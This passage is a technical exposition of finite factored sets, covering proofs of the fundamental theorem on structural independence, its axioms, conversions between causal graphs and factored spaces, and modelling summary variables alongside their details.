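- **R determines X.** If it didn't, C would contain two outcomes s and t with the same R-coordinates and different values of X. Choose a distribution that puts nearly all its probability on s. Then change the factors in N one at a time until nearly all the probability is on t. This changes the probability of X = X(s) given C from almost 1 to almost 0, though no factor in N can affect it.
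- **R disintegrates C.** Changing the factors in N never affects X given C. If we concentrate them on any one combination that occurs in C, we learn that conditioning on this combination doesn't affect X either, so X is independent of U_N given C. This holds under every factorizing distribution, so by the earlier argument no factor is relevant to both X and U_N. The factors in R are relevant to X, so they are irrelevant to U_N. Now take any s and t in C, and concentrate the factors in R on the coordinates of s. Given C, U_N still takes its value from t with the same positive probability as before, while U_R almost certainly takes its value from s. The two values must therefore occur together somewhere in C. So C contains the hybrid of s and t, which is what disintegration requires.

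R therefore generates X given C. The history of X given C is the smallest generating set, so it lies inside R. No factor is relevant to both X and Y, so their histories are disjoint.

This last step characterizes histories without mentioning products. A factor belongs to H(X | C) exactly when changing its distribution alone can change the distribution of X given C. In the bag example, the coin's history given a first toss of heads contains the first luck. With the original numbers, the probability of the heads-prone coin given that toss is 2/3. If the first luck were always "heads anyway", the toss would be no evidence about the coin, and the probability would be 1/2. Changing the second luck's distribution would not affect the coin's probability given the first toss.

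Mayer gives two reasons against defining the history as the set of relevant factors. Relevance is an indirect notion that gives little idea of which variables have disjoint histories, and soundness is hard to prove from it directly.

### Garrabrant's proof by polynomials

The 2021 proof also uses polynomials, but a different kind. Garrabrant introduces a variable for every part of every factor. For two coins these are h₁, t₁, h₂ and t₂, one for each side of each coin. Each outcome becomes the product of its parts, and an event becomes the sum of its outcomes. Garrabrant calls the result the event's *characteristic polynomial*. The whole space has the polynomial

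h₁h₂ + h₁t₂ + t₁h₂ + t₁t₂ = (h₁ + t₁)(h₂ + t₂),

and the event that the coins match has h₁h₂ + t₁t₂, which does not factor. If we substitute the probabilities of the parts for the variables, we get the probability of the event.

An event that is a product of two parts has a polynomial that factors in the same way. Garrabrant shows that the irreducible factors of an event's polynomial correspond one-to-one to its blocks. That turns the structural test into algebra. X and Y are structurally independent given C exactly when

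poly(C) · poly(A ∩ B ∩ C) = poly(A ∩ C) · poly(B ∩ C)

for every event A of the form X = x and every event B of the form Y = y. It is also equivalent that poly(C) divides the right-hand side in every such case. For the coins without conditioning, "coin 1 is heads" has the polynomial h₁(h₂ + t₂) and "coin 2 is heads" has (h₁ + t₁)h₂. Their product is h₁h₂ times the polynomial of the whole space, so it passes. Given a match, both events have the polynomial h₁h₂, and h₁h₂ + t₁t₂ does not divide h₁²h₂².

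Substituting probabilities into the equation proves soundness. To prove completeness, suppose the equation holds whenever the variables are the probabilities of some factorizing distribution. Rescaling any positive numbers within each factor turns them into such probabilities and multiplies both sides by the same amount, so the equation holds for all positive numbers. Polynomials that agree on all positive inputs are identical, so the two sides are the same polynomial.

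The last step is to show from the identity that the two histories share no block. Suppose some block belongs to both histories, and let p be its irreducible polynomial. Since p divides poly(C), it divides poly(A ∩ C) · poly(B ∩ C) for every A and B. An irreducible polynomial that divides a product divides at least one of its factors. So p divides poly(A ∩ C) for every value of X, or it divides poly(B ∩ C) for every value of Y, because otherwise we could pick an A and a B for which it divided neither. If p divides all the polynomials for X, each event A ∩ C allows every combination of values in that block that C allows, regardless of the other coordinates. Then X does not depend on the block, which contradicts the assumption that the block is in its history.

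Once the algebra is in place, this argument is shorter than the 2024 one, and it explains why blocks behave much like prime factors. But it needs unique factorization for polynomials with a variable for each part of each factor. In *Countably Factored Spaces*, Alex Appel could prove only soundness for infinite spaces, because these polynomials become uncountable sums of infinite products, and he suspected that completeness would need a different kind of proof. The 2024 argument needs only the fact that a nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots, and Mayer later adapted it to infinite spaces.

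### Fair coins and accidental independence

Completeness guarantees that when histories overlap, at least one factorizing distribution makes the variables dependent. It does not determine how many others make them independent. The standard example uses two coins with sides numbered 0 and 1. Their XOR ("exclusive or") is 0 if they show the same number and 1 if they show different numbers, so it is equivalent to the match variable. Coin 1 and the XOR have overlapping histories, but they are independent if both coins are fair.

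The independence disappears if coin 2 is even slightly unfair. Suppose coin 2 shows 0 with probability 0.51. The XOR is 0 when the coins match, so it is 0 with probability 0.51 if coin 1 shows 0 and with probability 0.49 if coin 1 shows 1. The text of the 2024 paper biases coin 1 instead, which leaves the independence intact.

The full picture is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that coin 1 shows 0, and q the probability that coin 2 does. Then

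P(coin 1 = 0, XOR = 0) − P(coin 1 = 0) · P(XOR = 0) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

This is zero only if q = ½ or if coin 1 always lands the same way. The factorizing distributions of two coins form a square with coordinates p and q, and coin 1 and the XOR are independent only on the line segments q = ½, p = 0 and p = 1.

*Strong completeness* generalizes this picture. A set of factorizing distributions is open if, along with each distribution in it, it contains all factorizing distributions close enough to that one. If X and Y are independent given Z throughout some non-empty open set, they are structurally independent given Z. The proof reuses the blending trick. Start at a distribution P in the open set, and blend it factor by factor towards any other factorizing distribution Q. For events A, B and C as before,

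P^λ(A ∩ B ∩ C) · P^λ(C) − P^λ(A ∩ C) · P^λ(B ∩ C)

is a polynomial in λ. For small λ the blend is still in the open set, so the polynomial is zero there. It then has infinitely many roots, so it is zero for all λ, including λ = 1, where the blend is Q. Since Q was arbitrary, X and Y are independent given Z under every factorizing distribution, and ordinary completeness does the rest.

Mayer states that if X and Y are not structurally independent given Z, the distributions that still make them independent given Z form a closed set that is nowhere dense, meaning that it contains no open region. Garrabrant stated only the ordinary theorem in 2021, but the polynomial proof would have given this result too, since two polynomials that agree on an open set of inputs are identical.

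For a finite space, the accidental cases also have zero volume. A quick alternative to computing histories is therefore to draw the probabilities of each factor at random from a continuous distribution and calculate exactly whether X and Y are independent given Z. If the structure does not force the independence, the chance of drawing an accidental one is zero. For coin 1 and the XOR, drawing p = 0.3 and q = 0.6 makes the joint probability differ from the product of the marginals by 0.3 · 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.042, so this one draw shows that the structure does not force them to be independent.

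In *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, Mayer uses the fundamental theorem to justify assuming that an observed independence is structural. Strong completeness supports that step, but data never show exact independence. Telling 0.51 from 0.49 at two standard errors takes about 10,000 tosses of the pair, so with less data, a slightly unfair coin 2 looks the same as a fair one. Also, distributions with non-structural independences are nowhere dense in the space of all distributions, but they may still be common in practice. The one-time pad, for example, encrypts each bit of a message by taking its XOR with a bit of a random key. The encrypted bit is independent of the message only if the key bit is exactly fair, and people who build such systems work to make it fair. Anyone who took that independence to be structural would wrongly conclude that the message has no part in producing the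 encrypted text.

### Six axioms

Independence in probability, d-separation and structural independence are all relations of the form "X is separated from Y given Z". Researchers compare such relations by the general rules, or axioms, that they satisfy. In the table below, ⊥ stands for the relation named at the top of each column, and (Y, W) is the joint variable of Y and W.

| Axiom | Rule | Probability | d-separation | Structural independence |
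|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If X ⊥ Y given Z, then Y ⊥ X given Z | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposition | If X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z, then X ⊥ Y given Z | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak union | If X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z, then X ⊥ Y given (Z, W) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contraction | If X ⊥ Y given Z and X ⊥ W given (Z, Y), then X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intersection | If X ⊥ Y given (Z, W) and X ⊥ W given (Z, Y), then X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z | Only in special cases, such as when every combination of values has positive probability | Yes | No |
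| Composition | If X ⊥ Y given Z and X ⊥ W given Z, then X ⊥ (Y, W) given Z | No | Yes | Yes |

A relation that satisfies the first four axioms is a *semigraphoid*. Mathematicians usually state these axioms for disjoint sets of variables. Garrabrant's version also applies when the sets overlap or when some variables are functions of others.

With the fundamental theorem in hand, the first four axioms cost nothing for structural independence. Each of them holds in every single distribution, so it also holds for "independent in every factorizing distribution". Garrabrant proved them before the theorem, directly from histories. The proof of contraction uses a chain rule:

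H((Y, W) | C) = H(Y | C) ∪ ⋃ H(W | C, Y = y),

where the large union runs over the values y that Y takes in C. Take coin 1 and the match variable as Y and W. The history of coin 1 is {1}. Given either result of coin 1, the history of the match variable is {2}. The chain rule therefore gives {1, 2} for the pair. To prove contraction, suppose X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Z, Y), and let C be one value of Z. The history of X given C is disjoint from H(Y | C) by assumption. Conditioning on Y = y as well does not change the history of X, because X and Y are structurally independent given C, so it is also disjoint from each H(W | C, Y = y). It is therefore disjoint from the whole union.

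Structural independence satisfies composition, but probabilistic independence can violate it. With two fair coins and their XOR, for example, coin 1 is independent of coin 2 and of the XOR separately, but coin 2 and the XOR together determine coin 1.

Structural independence doesn't allow this, because the history of the pair (Y, W) is the union of the separate histories. If H(X | C) shares no factor with H(Y | C) or H(W | C), it shares none with their union. The fair coins aren't a counterexample, because coin 1 is not structurally independent of the XOR. d-separation satisfies composition for a similar reason. A walk from X to the set {Y, W} ends at Y or W, so if no walk connects X to either node, none connects X to the set.

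We can't get composition from the theorem the way we got the first four axioms, because it can fail in individual distributions. Under a single factorizing distribution, X may be independent of Y and of W separately but not of the pair, as with the fair coins. Composition holds here only because structural independence requires independence under *all* factorizing distributions. If X is independent of Y and of W separately under every factorizing distribution, it is also independent of the pair under every one.

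We can therefore test X against a large group of variables one at a time. If X is structurally independent of each of ten binary variables, it is structurally independent of all ten together. Ten checks of probabilistic independence would establish very little about whether X is independent of the 1,024 combinations of their values.

Composition also explains why no factored space can make all three pairwise independences between two fair coins and their XOR structural. If all three were structural, coin 1 would be structurally independent of the pair formed by coin 2 and the XOR. Coin 1 is a function of that pair, so it would be structurally independent of itself and therefore constant. This argument holds for a factored space of any size, so adding hidden factors doesn't help. At least one of the three independences must come from the particular probabilities rather than the structure.

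Intersection fails for structural independence because variables can determine each other. Let X be the result of a coin flip, and let Y and W be two written records of it that are always accurate. Given W, X is constant and has an empty history, so X ⊥ Y | W, and X ⊥ W | Y for the same reason. Intersection would then imply that X is structurally independent of Y and W together, which is false. It fails even if every outcome of the factored space has positive probability, because some combinations of values, such as one record of heads and one of tails, correspond to no outcome. d-separation always satisfies intersection, so no causal graph on these three variables can have exactly their independences.

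## Converting causal graphs and structural causal models

Every causal graph with finitely many values at each node has a matching factored space, though some factored spaces have no matching causal graph. Mayer's 2023 thesis, summarized in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, gives a conversion under which nodes are structurally independent exactly when they are d-separated.

The conversion gives each node a separate factor for every combination of values its parents (its direct causes) can take. Each factor specifies the node's value when its parents take that combination. A single luck factor per node, which we used for the bag of bent coins, would require a rule for combining the luck with the parents' values, and a graph doesn't include one.

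In symbols, node v with parents pa(v) gets a factor Ω₍ᵥ,ₚ₎ for each combination p of the parents' values, and each such factor is a copy of the set of values v can take. The node variable reads the factor that its parents select:

Xᵥ(ω) = ω₍ᵥ,ₚ₎, where p is the combination of values that the parents take at ω.

A node without parents has a single factor. Since the graph has no cycles, we can always evaluate a node's parents before the node itself.

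### The chain A → B → C

Let A be whether it rains, B whether the road is wet and C whether there is an accident, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A has one factor. B and C each have one parent with two values, so they have two factors each. That makes 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 factors and 2⁵ = 32 points.

| Factor | What it holds | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | Whether it rains | 0.3 |
| b₀ | Whether the road is wet if it doesn't rain | 0.1 |
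| b₁ | Whether the road is wet if it rains | 0.9 |
| c₀ | Whether there is an accident if the road is dry | 0.01 |
| c₁ | Whether there is an accident if the road is wet | 0.05 |

At the point (a, b₀, b₁, c₀, c₁) = (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), it rains, so B takes the value of b₁, which is 1, and the road is wet. C therefore takes the value of c₁, which is 0, and there is no accident. The values of b₀ and c₀ are not used. Two factors are unused at every point, so each of the eight possible observations corresponds to four of the 32 points.

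Without conditioning, the history of A is {a}, that of B is {a, b₀, b₁}, and that of C is all five factors. A and C are therefore not structurally independent.

Now suppose the road is dry. Then (a, b₀, b₁) can be (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 0), and c₀ and c₁ can take any values, so the event has 16 points. Each of a, b₀ and b₁ takes 2 values in the event while the other two take 3 combinations, so separating one from the others would require 6 combinations instead of 4. These three factors therefore form a single block, and c₀ and c₁ are a block each. C equals c₀ when the road is dry. When it is wet, the blocks are the same but C equals c₁.

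| Event | History of A | History of C | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | {a} | {a, b₀, b₁, c₀, c₁} | a |
| Road is dry (B = 0) | {a, b₀, b₁} | {c₀} | none |
| Road is wet (B = 1) | {a, b₀, b₁} | {c₁} | none |

The histories are disjoint at both values of B, so A and C are structurally independent given B, as d-separation requires.

The fork A ← B → C also has five factors and 32 points, but the collider A → B ← C has six factors and 64 points, because B needs one factor for each of the four combinations of A and C. This collider is the first example in Thomas Kehrenberg's *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples*, posted in March 2022.

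In general, a node with k parents of m values each needs mᵏ factors, one for each row of its conditional probability table. Anyone specifying the probabilities has to fill in those rows anyway, but the set of points becomes unmanageable. Ten binary parents require 1,024 factors, and if the node is binary too, those factors alone have 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations of values. Even a chain of ten binary nodes, with only 19 factors, has 524,288 points for its 1,024 possible observations.

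### What the conversion preserves

Take any distribution that satisfies the graph's Markov condition, and give factor (v, p) the probabilities of v given p. The nodes have the joint values x exactly when, for each node v, the factor selected by the parents' values in x holds xᵥ. These are different factors, one for each node, so their probabilities multiply:

P(X = x) = ∏ᵥ P(xᵥ | x₍ₚₐ₍ᵥ₎₎).

In the chain, the probability of rain, a wet road and an accident together is 0.3 · 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.0135. Every distribution that satisfies the Markov condition therefore comes from a factorizing distribution on the product. Conversely, every factorizing distribution gives the nodes a joint distribution of this form, which satisfies the Markov condition.

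Verma and Pearl's theorem shows that nodes are d-separated exactly when they are conditionally independent in every distribution that satisfies the Markov condition. The fundamental theorem shows that they are structurally independent exactly when they are conditionally independent in every factorizing distribution. Both families give the nodes the same set of joint distributions, so d-separation and structural independence agree, for groups of nodes as well as single nodes.

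Ancestry survives as well, provided each node has at least two values. The history of a node consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors. It needs nothing else, since those factors determine it. To see that it needs all of them, pick any factor (u, q) of an ancestor u. Choose the other factors so that u's parents take the values q and each node on a path from u to v responds to the node before it. Changing the chosen factor then changes v. So H(Xᵤ) is contained in H(Xᵥ) exactly when u is v or one of its ancestors. (A sentence in Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* has this the wrong way round.)

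We can therefore recover the whole graph from the factored space. The chain and the fork have the same d-separations, but in the chain A's history is contained in B's, and in the fork B's is contained in A's. As Mayer points out, d-separation determines which nodes have an arrow between them and the direction of some arrows, and ancestry determines the remaining directions.

### Noise variables as factors

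A structural causal model contains more information than a graph, because it includes the rule by which causes produce their effect. In the definition that Mayer takes from Pearl, each observed variable Vᵢ satisfies

Vᵢ = Fᵢ(Uᵢ, the parents of Vᵢ),

where Fᵢ is a fixed function and Uᵢ is a noise variable that represents everything else that influences Vᵢ. If the noise variables are independent and the graph has no cycles, the model is already a factored space. The noise variables are its factors, and substituting the equations into one another writes every observed variable as a function of them.

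In the bag of bent coins example, the coin and the two luck factors are the noise variables of a structural causal model with the graph first toss ← coin → second toss. Converting this model gives three factors and 18 points, whereas converting the graph would have given five factors and 32 points.

Mayer applies the fundamental theorem to these models with the noise variables as the independent family. Disjoint histories then identify the independences that hold for every choice of noise distributions when the functions Fᵢ are fixed. Mayer presents this criterion as the counterpart of d-separation that structural causal models had lacked. It applies to any function of the observed variables, not only to the nodes as d-separation does.

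d-separation remains sound here, since independent noise guarantees the Markov condition, but it can miss independences that come from the particular functions, as it did with the selector and the board. Suppose a weather bulletin reports temperature and wind, and a sailor decides whether to go out from the wind report and their mood. The causal graph is temperature → bulletin → sailing. The factors are the temperature, the wind and the mood, and the histories are:

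- **Temperature**: {temperature}
- **Bulletin**: {temperature, wind}
- **Sailing**: {wind, mood}

The graph has an open path from temperature to sailing, but their histories are disjoint. The bulletin is a direct cause of sailing but is not before it in structural time, because the sailor ignores half of the bulletin. Mayer proves that if every observed variable needs its own noise, as in this example, then a variable whose history is contained in another's is an ancestor of that other variable. The converse can fail, as it does for the bulletin and sailing. It cannot fail in the space built from the graph alone, which does not specify the sailor's rule.

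### Several responses or one noise variable

In the space built from the rain graph, b₀ and b₁ are separate factors, so the road's response to dry weather is independent of its response to rain. A single noise variable can link the two. Here are three models of the arrow from rain to wet road:

- **Separate responses.** b₀ and b₁ are independent, as in the graph conversion.
- **Shared luck.** One noise variable makes the road "always wet" (probability 0.1), "wet only in rain" (0.8) or "always dry" (0.1).
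- **Reversal.** One noise variable is 1 with probability 0.1, and the road is wet if exactly one of rain and the noise variable is 1.

In all three, the road is wet with probability 0.1 without rain and 0.9 with it. We cannot tell them apart by observation, because on any given day it either rains or it doesn't, so we see only one of the two responses. The observed probabilities depend on how often each response occurs, but not on how the two responses are correlated.

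A counterfactual question does depend on how they go together. Suppose it didn't rain. Would the road have been wet if it had?

| Model | Road was wet | Road was dry | Is rain structurally independent of whether B matches A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate responses | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| Shared luck | 1 | 8/9 | No |
| Reversal | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The two middle columns give the probability that rain would have left the road wet, given the road's actual state. With separate responses, the actual state is not evidence about how the road would have responded to rain, so the probability is 0.9 in both columns. With shared luck, a road that was wet without rain must have been "always wet", so the probability is 1. A dry road can't have been "always wet", and "wet only in rain" makes up 0.8 of the remaining 0.9, so the probability is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. In the reversal model, a wet road means that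 the noise variable is 1, so rain would have left the road dry.

For a real road, shared luck is the most sensible of the three, because a road that would be wet without rain, say because somebody had hosed it down, would almost certainly be wet with rain too. In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024), Galhotra and Halpern assume that a variable's responses to different settings of its parents are independent. This seems appropriate to them if all the parents, including those outside the model, are observable and screen the variable off from everything else.

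The road fails that test because the hose is missing from the graph. We can add the hose as a second parent of B and let it be on with probability 0.1. The road is wet whenever the hose is on, dry if there is neither rain nor hose, and wet with probability 8/9 if there is rain but no hose. The overall probability of a wet road is still 0.1 without rain and 0.9 with rain. If the road was wet without rain, the hose must have been on, so the road would also have been wet in rain. If the road was dry without rain, the hose was off, so the road would have been wet in rain with probability 8/9. With the missing cause included, the graph conversion gives the same answers as shared luck, even though it still makes all the responses independent.

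According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Galhotra and Halpern's assumption is equivalent to the independence of potential outcomes, which are the values a variable would take under different settings of its causes. The assumption singles out one canonical structural causal model for a given network. The factors b₀ and b₁ are potential outcomes. To turn the factored space of a graph into a structural causal model, we can bundle all the factors of each node into one noise variable.

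The assumption is also stronger than d-separation requires. Galhotra and Halpern cite a result by Richardson and Halpern that the independences of a network depend on the equations of *different* variables being independent of each other. This holds in all three models of the road, which differ only in the responses of one variable.

The table's last column is about independence between functions of the variables. Whether or not it rains, the road matches the weather (wet in rain, dry otherwise) with probability 0.9. Rain is therefore independent of the match in all three models. In the reversal model, the match depends only on the noise variable, so the independence is structural. In the space built from the graph, the match has the history {a, b₀, b₁}, which overlaps with rain's history, {a}, so the independence is not structural. Lowering the probability of b₁ from 0.9 to 0.8 would make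 rain and the match dependent.

This difference arises because structural independence depends on a whole family of distributions. With separate responses, the two probabilities of a wet road can be any pair of numbers. In the reversal model they must add up to 1, and with shared luck the second only has to be at least as large as the first. So models with the same observed distribution can differ in which of its independences would still hold if the probabilities changed. Mayer gives a real-valued example in which V₁ is independent of V₁ + V₂, and uses it to find a causal direction. The independence is structural if, say, V₂ = U₂ − V₁, because the sum is then the noise U₂.

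If only the causal graph is known, there is little choice but to convert it. The conversion is reliable for independences among the nodes themselves, but its results for counterfactuals and for functions of several nodes depend on the extra assumption. It is therefore better to build the space from the mechanism if the mechanism is known.

### From factors back to graphs

J Bostock tried the opposite conversion in January 2024. *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets* starts from the histories of three variables X, Y and Z, drawn as three overlapping circles. Each of the seven regions either contains a factor or does not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 diagrams. Factors that belong to only one history do not affect the graph, so 16 diagrams remain. Bostock hoped to pair each with one graph, or with one class of graphs that imply the same independences, of which there are 11 on three nodes. This was impossible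 because a distribution can satisfy several graphs from different classes at once.

Bostock therefore paired diagrams with *compatible sets*. A set of graphs is compatible if some distribution satisfies all the graphs in it and no others. There are 16 diagrams but only 15 compatible sets, because the two diagrams in which every pair of variables shares a factor are paired with the same set. In that case, it makes no difference whether all three variables also share a factor.

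The pairing depends on an assumption that Bostock describes as no information being lost, meaning that each variable's value determines the value of every factor in its history. Conditioning on Z then fixes all of Z's factors, so X and Y are independent given Z exactly when Z's history contains every factor that X and Y share. The table applies this rule to the 16 diagrams. "Chains through Y" includes the fork with Y in the middle. Adding arrows to a graph that fits always gives another graph that fits.

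| Which variables share a factor | Diagrams | Graphs with the fewest arrows that fit | Does one graph have exactly these independences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No arrows | Yes |
| X and Y only | 3 | One arrow, between X and Y | Yes |
| X and Y; Y and Z | 3 | X → Y ← Z and chains through Y | No |
| X and Y; Y and Z; all three | 3 | Chains through Y | Yes |
| All three only | 1 | Chains through X, Y or Z | No |
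| X and Y; all three | 3 | Chains through X or Y | No |
| Every pair, with or without all three | 2 | An arrow between every pair | Yes |

Seven of the 16 diagrams thus have no graph that captures their independences exactly. Bostock's example of a single factor shared by all three variables is a temperature in Fahrenheit, Celsius and kelvin. Given any one reading, the other two are independent, but no single graph implies all three independences. If we replace kelvin with the phase of water, the phase is independent of either reading given the other, and representing both independences again takes two graphs.

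In the January post, the proof for the third row gives only the collider, but elsewhere Bostock argues that any distribution satisfying the collider also satisfies the chain. A reader rightly objected to this claim, since two coins and a variable for whether they match satisfy the collider but not the chain. Bostock replied that the claim holds if no information is lost, and that this assumption was much stronger than it had first seemed. The match variable loses information, because it depends on both coins without revealing either.

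Most noisy systems violate the assumption. Bostock mentions three temperature measurements, each with its own error. After one measurement, a second still improves the estimate of the third, because none of them reveals the true temperature exactly. According to the table, however, any one measurement should make the other two independent, because the true temperature is the only factor they share.

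The spaces built from graphs in this section violate it too. In the five-factor chain, a belongs to all three histories, and b₀ and b₁ belong to those of B and C. According to the table, rain should be independent of the wet road given whether there was an accident, which is false. The table also gives the fork and the collider independences that they don't have. To recover the original graph from its factored space, we need the conditional histories as well as the overlaps between the unconditional ones.

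Bostock's February post, *Finite Factored Sets to Bayes Nets Part 2*, gives explicit rules for converting between diagrams and graphs with any number of variables. A graph fits a diagram if, in every group of variables that share a factor, one variable has paths of arrows to all the others that stay within the group. In the other direction, a set of graphs allows a group to share a factor if every graph in the set meets this condition for that group.

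The two rules do not always undo each other. If every pair of three variables shares a factor but all three share none, converting the diagram to graphs and back adds a factor shared by all three. The set of graphs generated by the colliders 1 → 2 ← 3 and 1 → 3 ← 2 also changes when converted to a diagram and back. Only variables 2 and 3 have an arrow between them in both colliders, so the diagram has a factor shared by 2 and 3 alone. Converting it back gives every graph with an arrow between 2 and 3, including ones in which variable 1 is unconnected. But converting a diagram to graphs, back to a diagram and to graphs again gives the same graphs as the first conversion. The rules are therefore inverses on the diagrams and sets of graphs that they produce.

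There are 1, 2, 15 and 1,218 such sets of graphs for one, two, three and four variables, respectively. Bostock first guessed 1,617 for four variables, then 1,577, and then counted them by computer. The number of diagrams to check grows doubly exponentially, and Bostock did not reach five variables. The January post also leaves open what happens when a distribution only nearly satisfies a graph, as is usual with real data.

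## Modelling detailed and summary variables together

The temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of its particles, and a thermometer responds to the temperature regardless of which particles are moving fast. Garrabrant and colleagues developed factored space models for systems like this, where we want one model to include the details, the summary and the effects of the summary. No causal graph over all of these variables has the right independences.

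Let X be a list of measurements, M their mean and Z a noisy effect of the mean. The natural graph is X → M → Z, and two conditional independences hold:

- **X ⊥ Z | M.** Given the mean, the individual measurements give no further information about Z.
- **M ⊥ Z | X.** Given the measurements, we already know the mean.

The graph implies the first of these facts but not the second. Any graph that implies both also implies that Z is independent of X and M together, because d-separation satisfies the intersection axiom, which probabilistic independence can violate. But Z is an effect of M, so these variables have no perfect map.

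We can also see this from the walks. If a graph connects Z to X or M without any conditioning, it has a collider-free path from Z to one of them, which we can end where it first reaches either. If it reaches X first, it avoids M and stays open when we condition on M, so the graph does not imply the first independence. If it reaches M first, it stays open given X, so the graph does not imply the second. The argument still holds if we add hidden nodes or give each measurement its own node.

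This causes problems for algorithms that learn graphs from data. The PC algorithm, a standard one, starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge whenever it finds a conditioning set that makes the pair independent. Here it deletes the X–Z edge because of the first independence and the M–Z edge because of the second, which leaves Z unconnected to its own cause. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) states more generally that PC is not sound when some relationships are deterministic.

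Faithfulness is usually defended on the grounds that violations are rare. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) cites the result that, in networks of yes-or-no variables, the choices of probabilities that violate faithfulness have measure zero, but adds that deterministic variables are a common source of violations. A mean is always a function of its measurements, so the violation it causes remains when the probabilities change slightly.

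### Marking the deterministic nodes

An obvious repair is to mark the nodes that are functions of their parents. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl did this in *Identifying Independence in Bayesian Networks* (1990), with a test they called D-separation, with a capital D. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, shows that D-separation is equivalent to ordinary d-separation with a larger conditioning set. To build this set, we start with the nodes we condition on, add every deterministic node whose parents are all in the set, and repeat until there are none left to add.

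In X → M → Z, conditioning on X adds M to the conditioning set. M then counts as known, which separates it from Z, so D-separation finds the independence that d-separation missed. This makes D-separation good enough for these three variables, but not for cases where the measurements are separate variables that we can condition on one at a time.

Suppose three particles have states X₁, X₂ and X₃, each either 0 or 1. T is the sum of the states, and a sensor takes a noisy reading of X₁ alone. Anyone who knows T, X₂ and X₃ can get X₁ by subtraction, so the sensor gives them no further information about it. D-separation does not detect this independence, because X₁ has no parents and so counts as known only if we condition on it directly.

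The equation X₁ + X₂ + X₃ = T lets us calculate any of the four variables from the other three, but an acyclic graph can represent only one of these calculations. If it represented two, two of the variables would be descendants of each other, forming a cycle. Mooij's own test, B-separation, uses graphs with separate nodes for variables and equations, but it has the same limitation because it treats a variable whose value comes from outside the system as known only if that variable is in the conditioning set.

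D-separation also doesn't depend on which function defines a node. Let B be 1 if T is at least 2 and 0 otherwise, and let Z be a noisy report of B. If the graph has arrows from T to B and from T to Z, D-separation does not imply that T and Z are independent given B. The graph T → B → Z does imply this, but drawing it requires already knowing that Z depends on T only through B.

### Three particles in a factored space

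To build the factored space, we take the three particles as factors 1, 2 and 3 and add a factor E for the error in the reading. E is 1 with probability 0.1, in which case Z is wrong. There are 2⁴ = 16 outcomes, and the other variables are functions of them:

- T = X₁ + X₂ + X₃
- B = 1 if T ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise
- Z = B if E = 0, and 1 − B if E = 1

Suppose each particle is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If X₁ = 1, at least one of the other two is also 1 with probability 3/4, so Z is 1 with probability 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.7. If X₁ = 0, Z is 1 with probability 0.3. The state of a single particle is therefore evidence about the reading. If we know that T = 1, the reading is 1 with probability 0.1, whichever particle is in state 1.

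The histories show that this does not depend on the particular probabilities. Given T = 1, the three particles form one block and E forms another. B is constant, so Z depends only on E. The other conditions work the same way.

| Event | History of all three particles | History of T | History of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3, E} |
| T = 0 or T = 3 (each separately) | empty | empty | {E} |
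| T = 1 or T = 2 (each separately) | {1, 2, 3} | empty | {E} |
| B = 0 or B = 1 (each separately) | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {E} |
| All three particles known | empty | empty | {E} |

The particles and Z have disjoint histories at every value of T, so T separates them. B also separates them, although it is coarser. Given B = 0, T may be 0 or 1, but the reading doesn't depend on which. The last row shows that T and Z are independent given the particles, which d-separation missed. By the fundamental theorem, these independences hold for any particle biases and any error rate, provided that the four factors are independent.

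Some summaries of the particles do not separate them from Z. For example, if we condition only on T being odd, T can be 1 or 3, so B still varies with the particles, and the history of Z contains them again. In general, a function of the particles separates them from Z exactly when it determines B. If B still varies for some value of the function, then within that event both B and the full list of particle states depend on a common block of particles, so the history of Z overlaps with that of the list. If B is constant, the history of Z contains only E.

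B is therefore the coarsest summary that works. There are 4,140 ways to partition the eight combinations of particle states, and 225 of them determine B, including the partition by T. D-separation requires a graph with a node and correct arrows for each summary of interest. In the factored space, all 4,140 summaries are already variables, and the same test applies to each.

In structural time, each particle is strictly before T, and T is strictly before Z. But T, B and the full list of particles all have the history {1, 2, 3}, so they are simultaneous. The hierarchy from details to summaries comes from which variables are functions of which, and it need not appear in the time order.

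### Causal abstraction

The main alternative is to give each level its own model. In *causal abstraction*, a low-level structural causal model describes the details, a high-level one describes the summaries, and a map τ turns each low-level state into a high-level state. The high-level model is faithful to the low-level one if intervening on the details and then applying τ gives the same result as applying τ and then making the corresponding intervention on the summaries.

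Rubenstein and colleagues formalized this in 2017 as an *exact transformation*. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, restate the definition. Each model has a set of allowed interventions, and a second map, ω, assigns a high-level intervention to each low-level one. For every allowed low-level intervention i, the maps must satisfy

P_high(after ω(i)) = τ(P_low(after i)),

where τ(P) is the distribution of the summary when the details have distribution P.

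In one example, n causes influence m effects, and each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. If the weights from each cause add up to the same number a, the mean effect is na/m times the mean cause, plus the mean noise, so a model with only the two means is an exact transformation of the full one. If the totals differ, two sets of values for the causes can have the same mean but produce different mean effects, so the mean cause is no longer an adequate summary.

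Beckers and Halpern consider this definition too weak. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and each model has just one possible outcome, two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. They therefore require the equation to hold for every low-level distribution, with a suitable high-level distribution for each.

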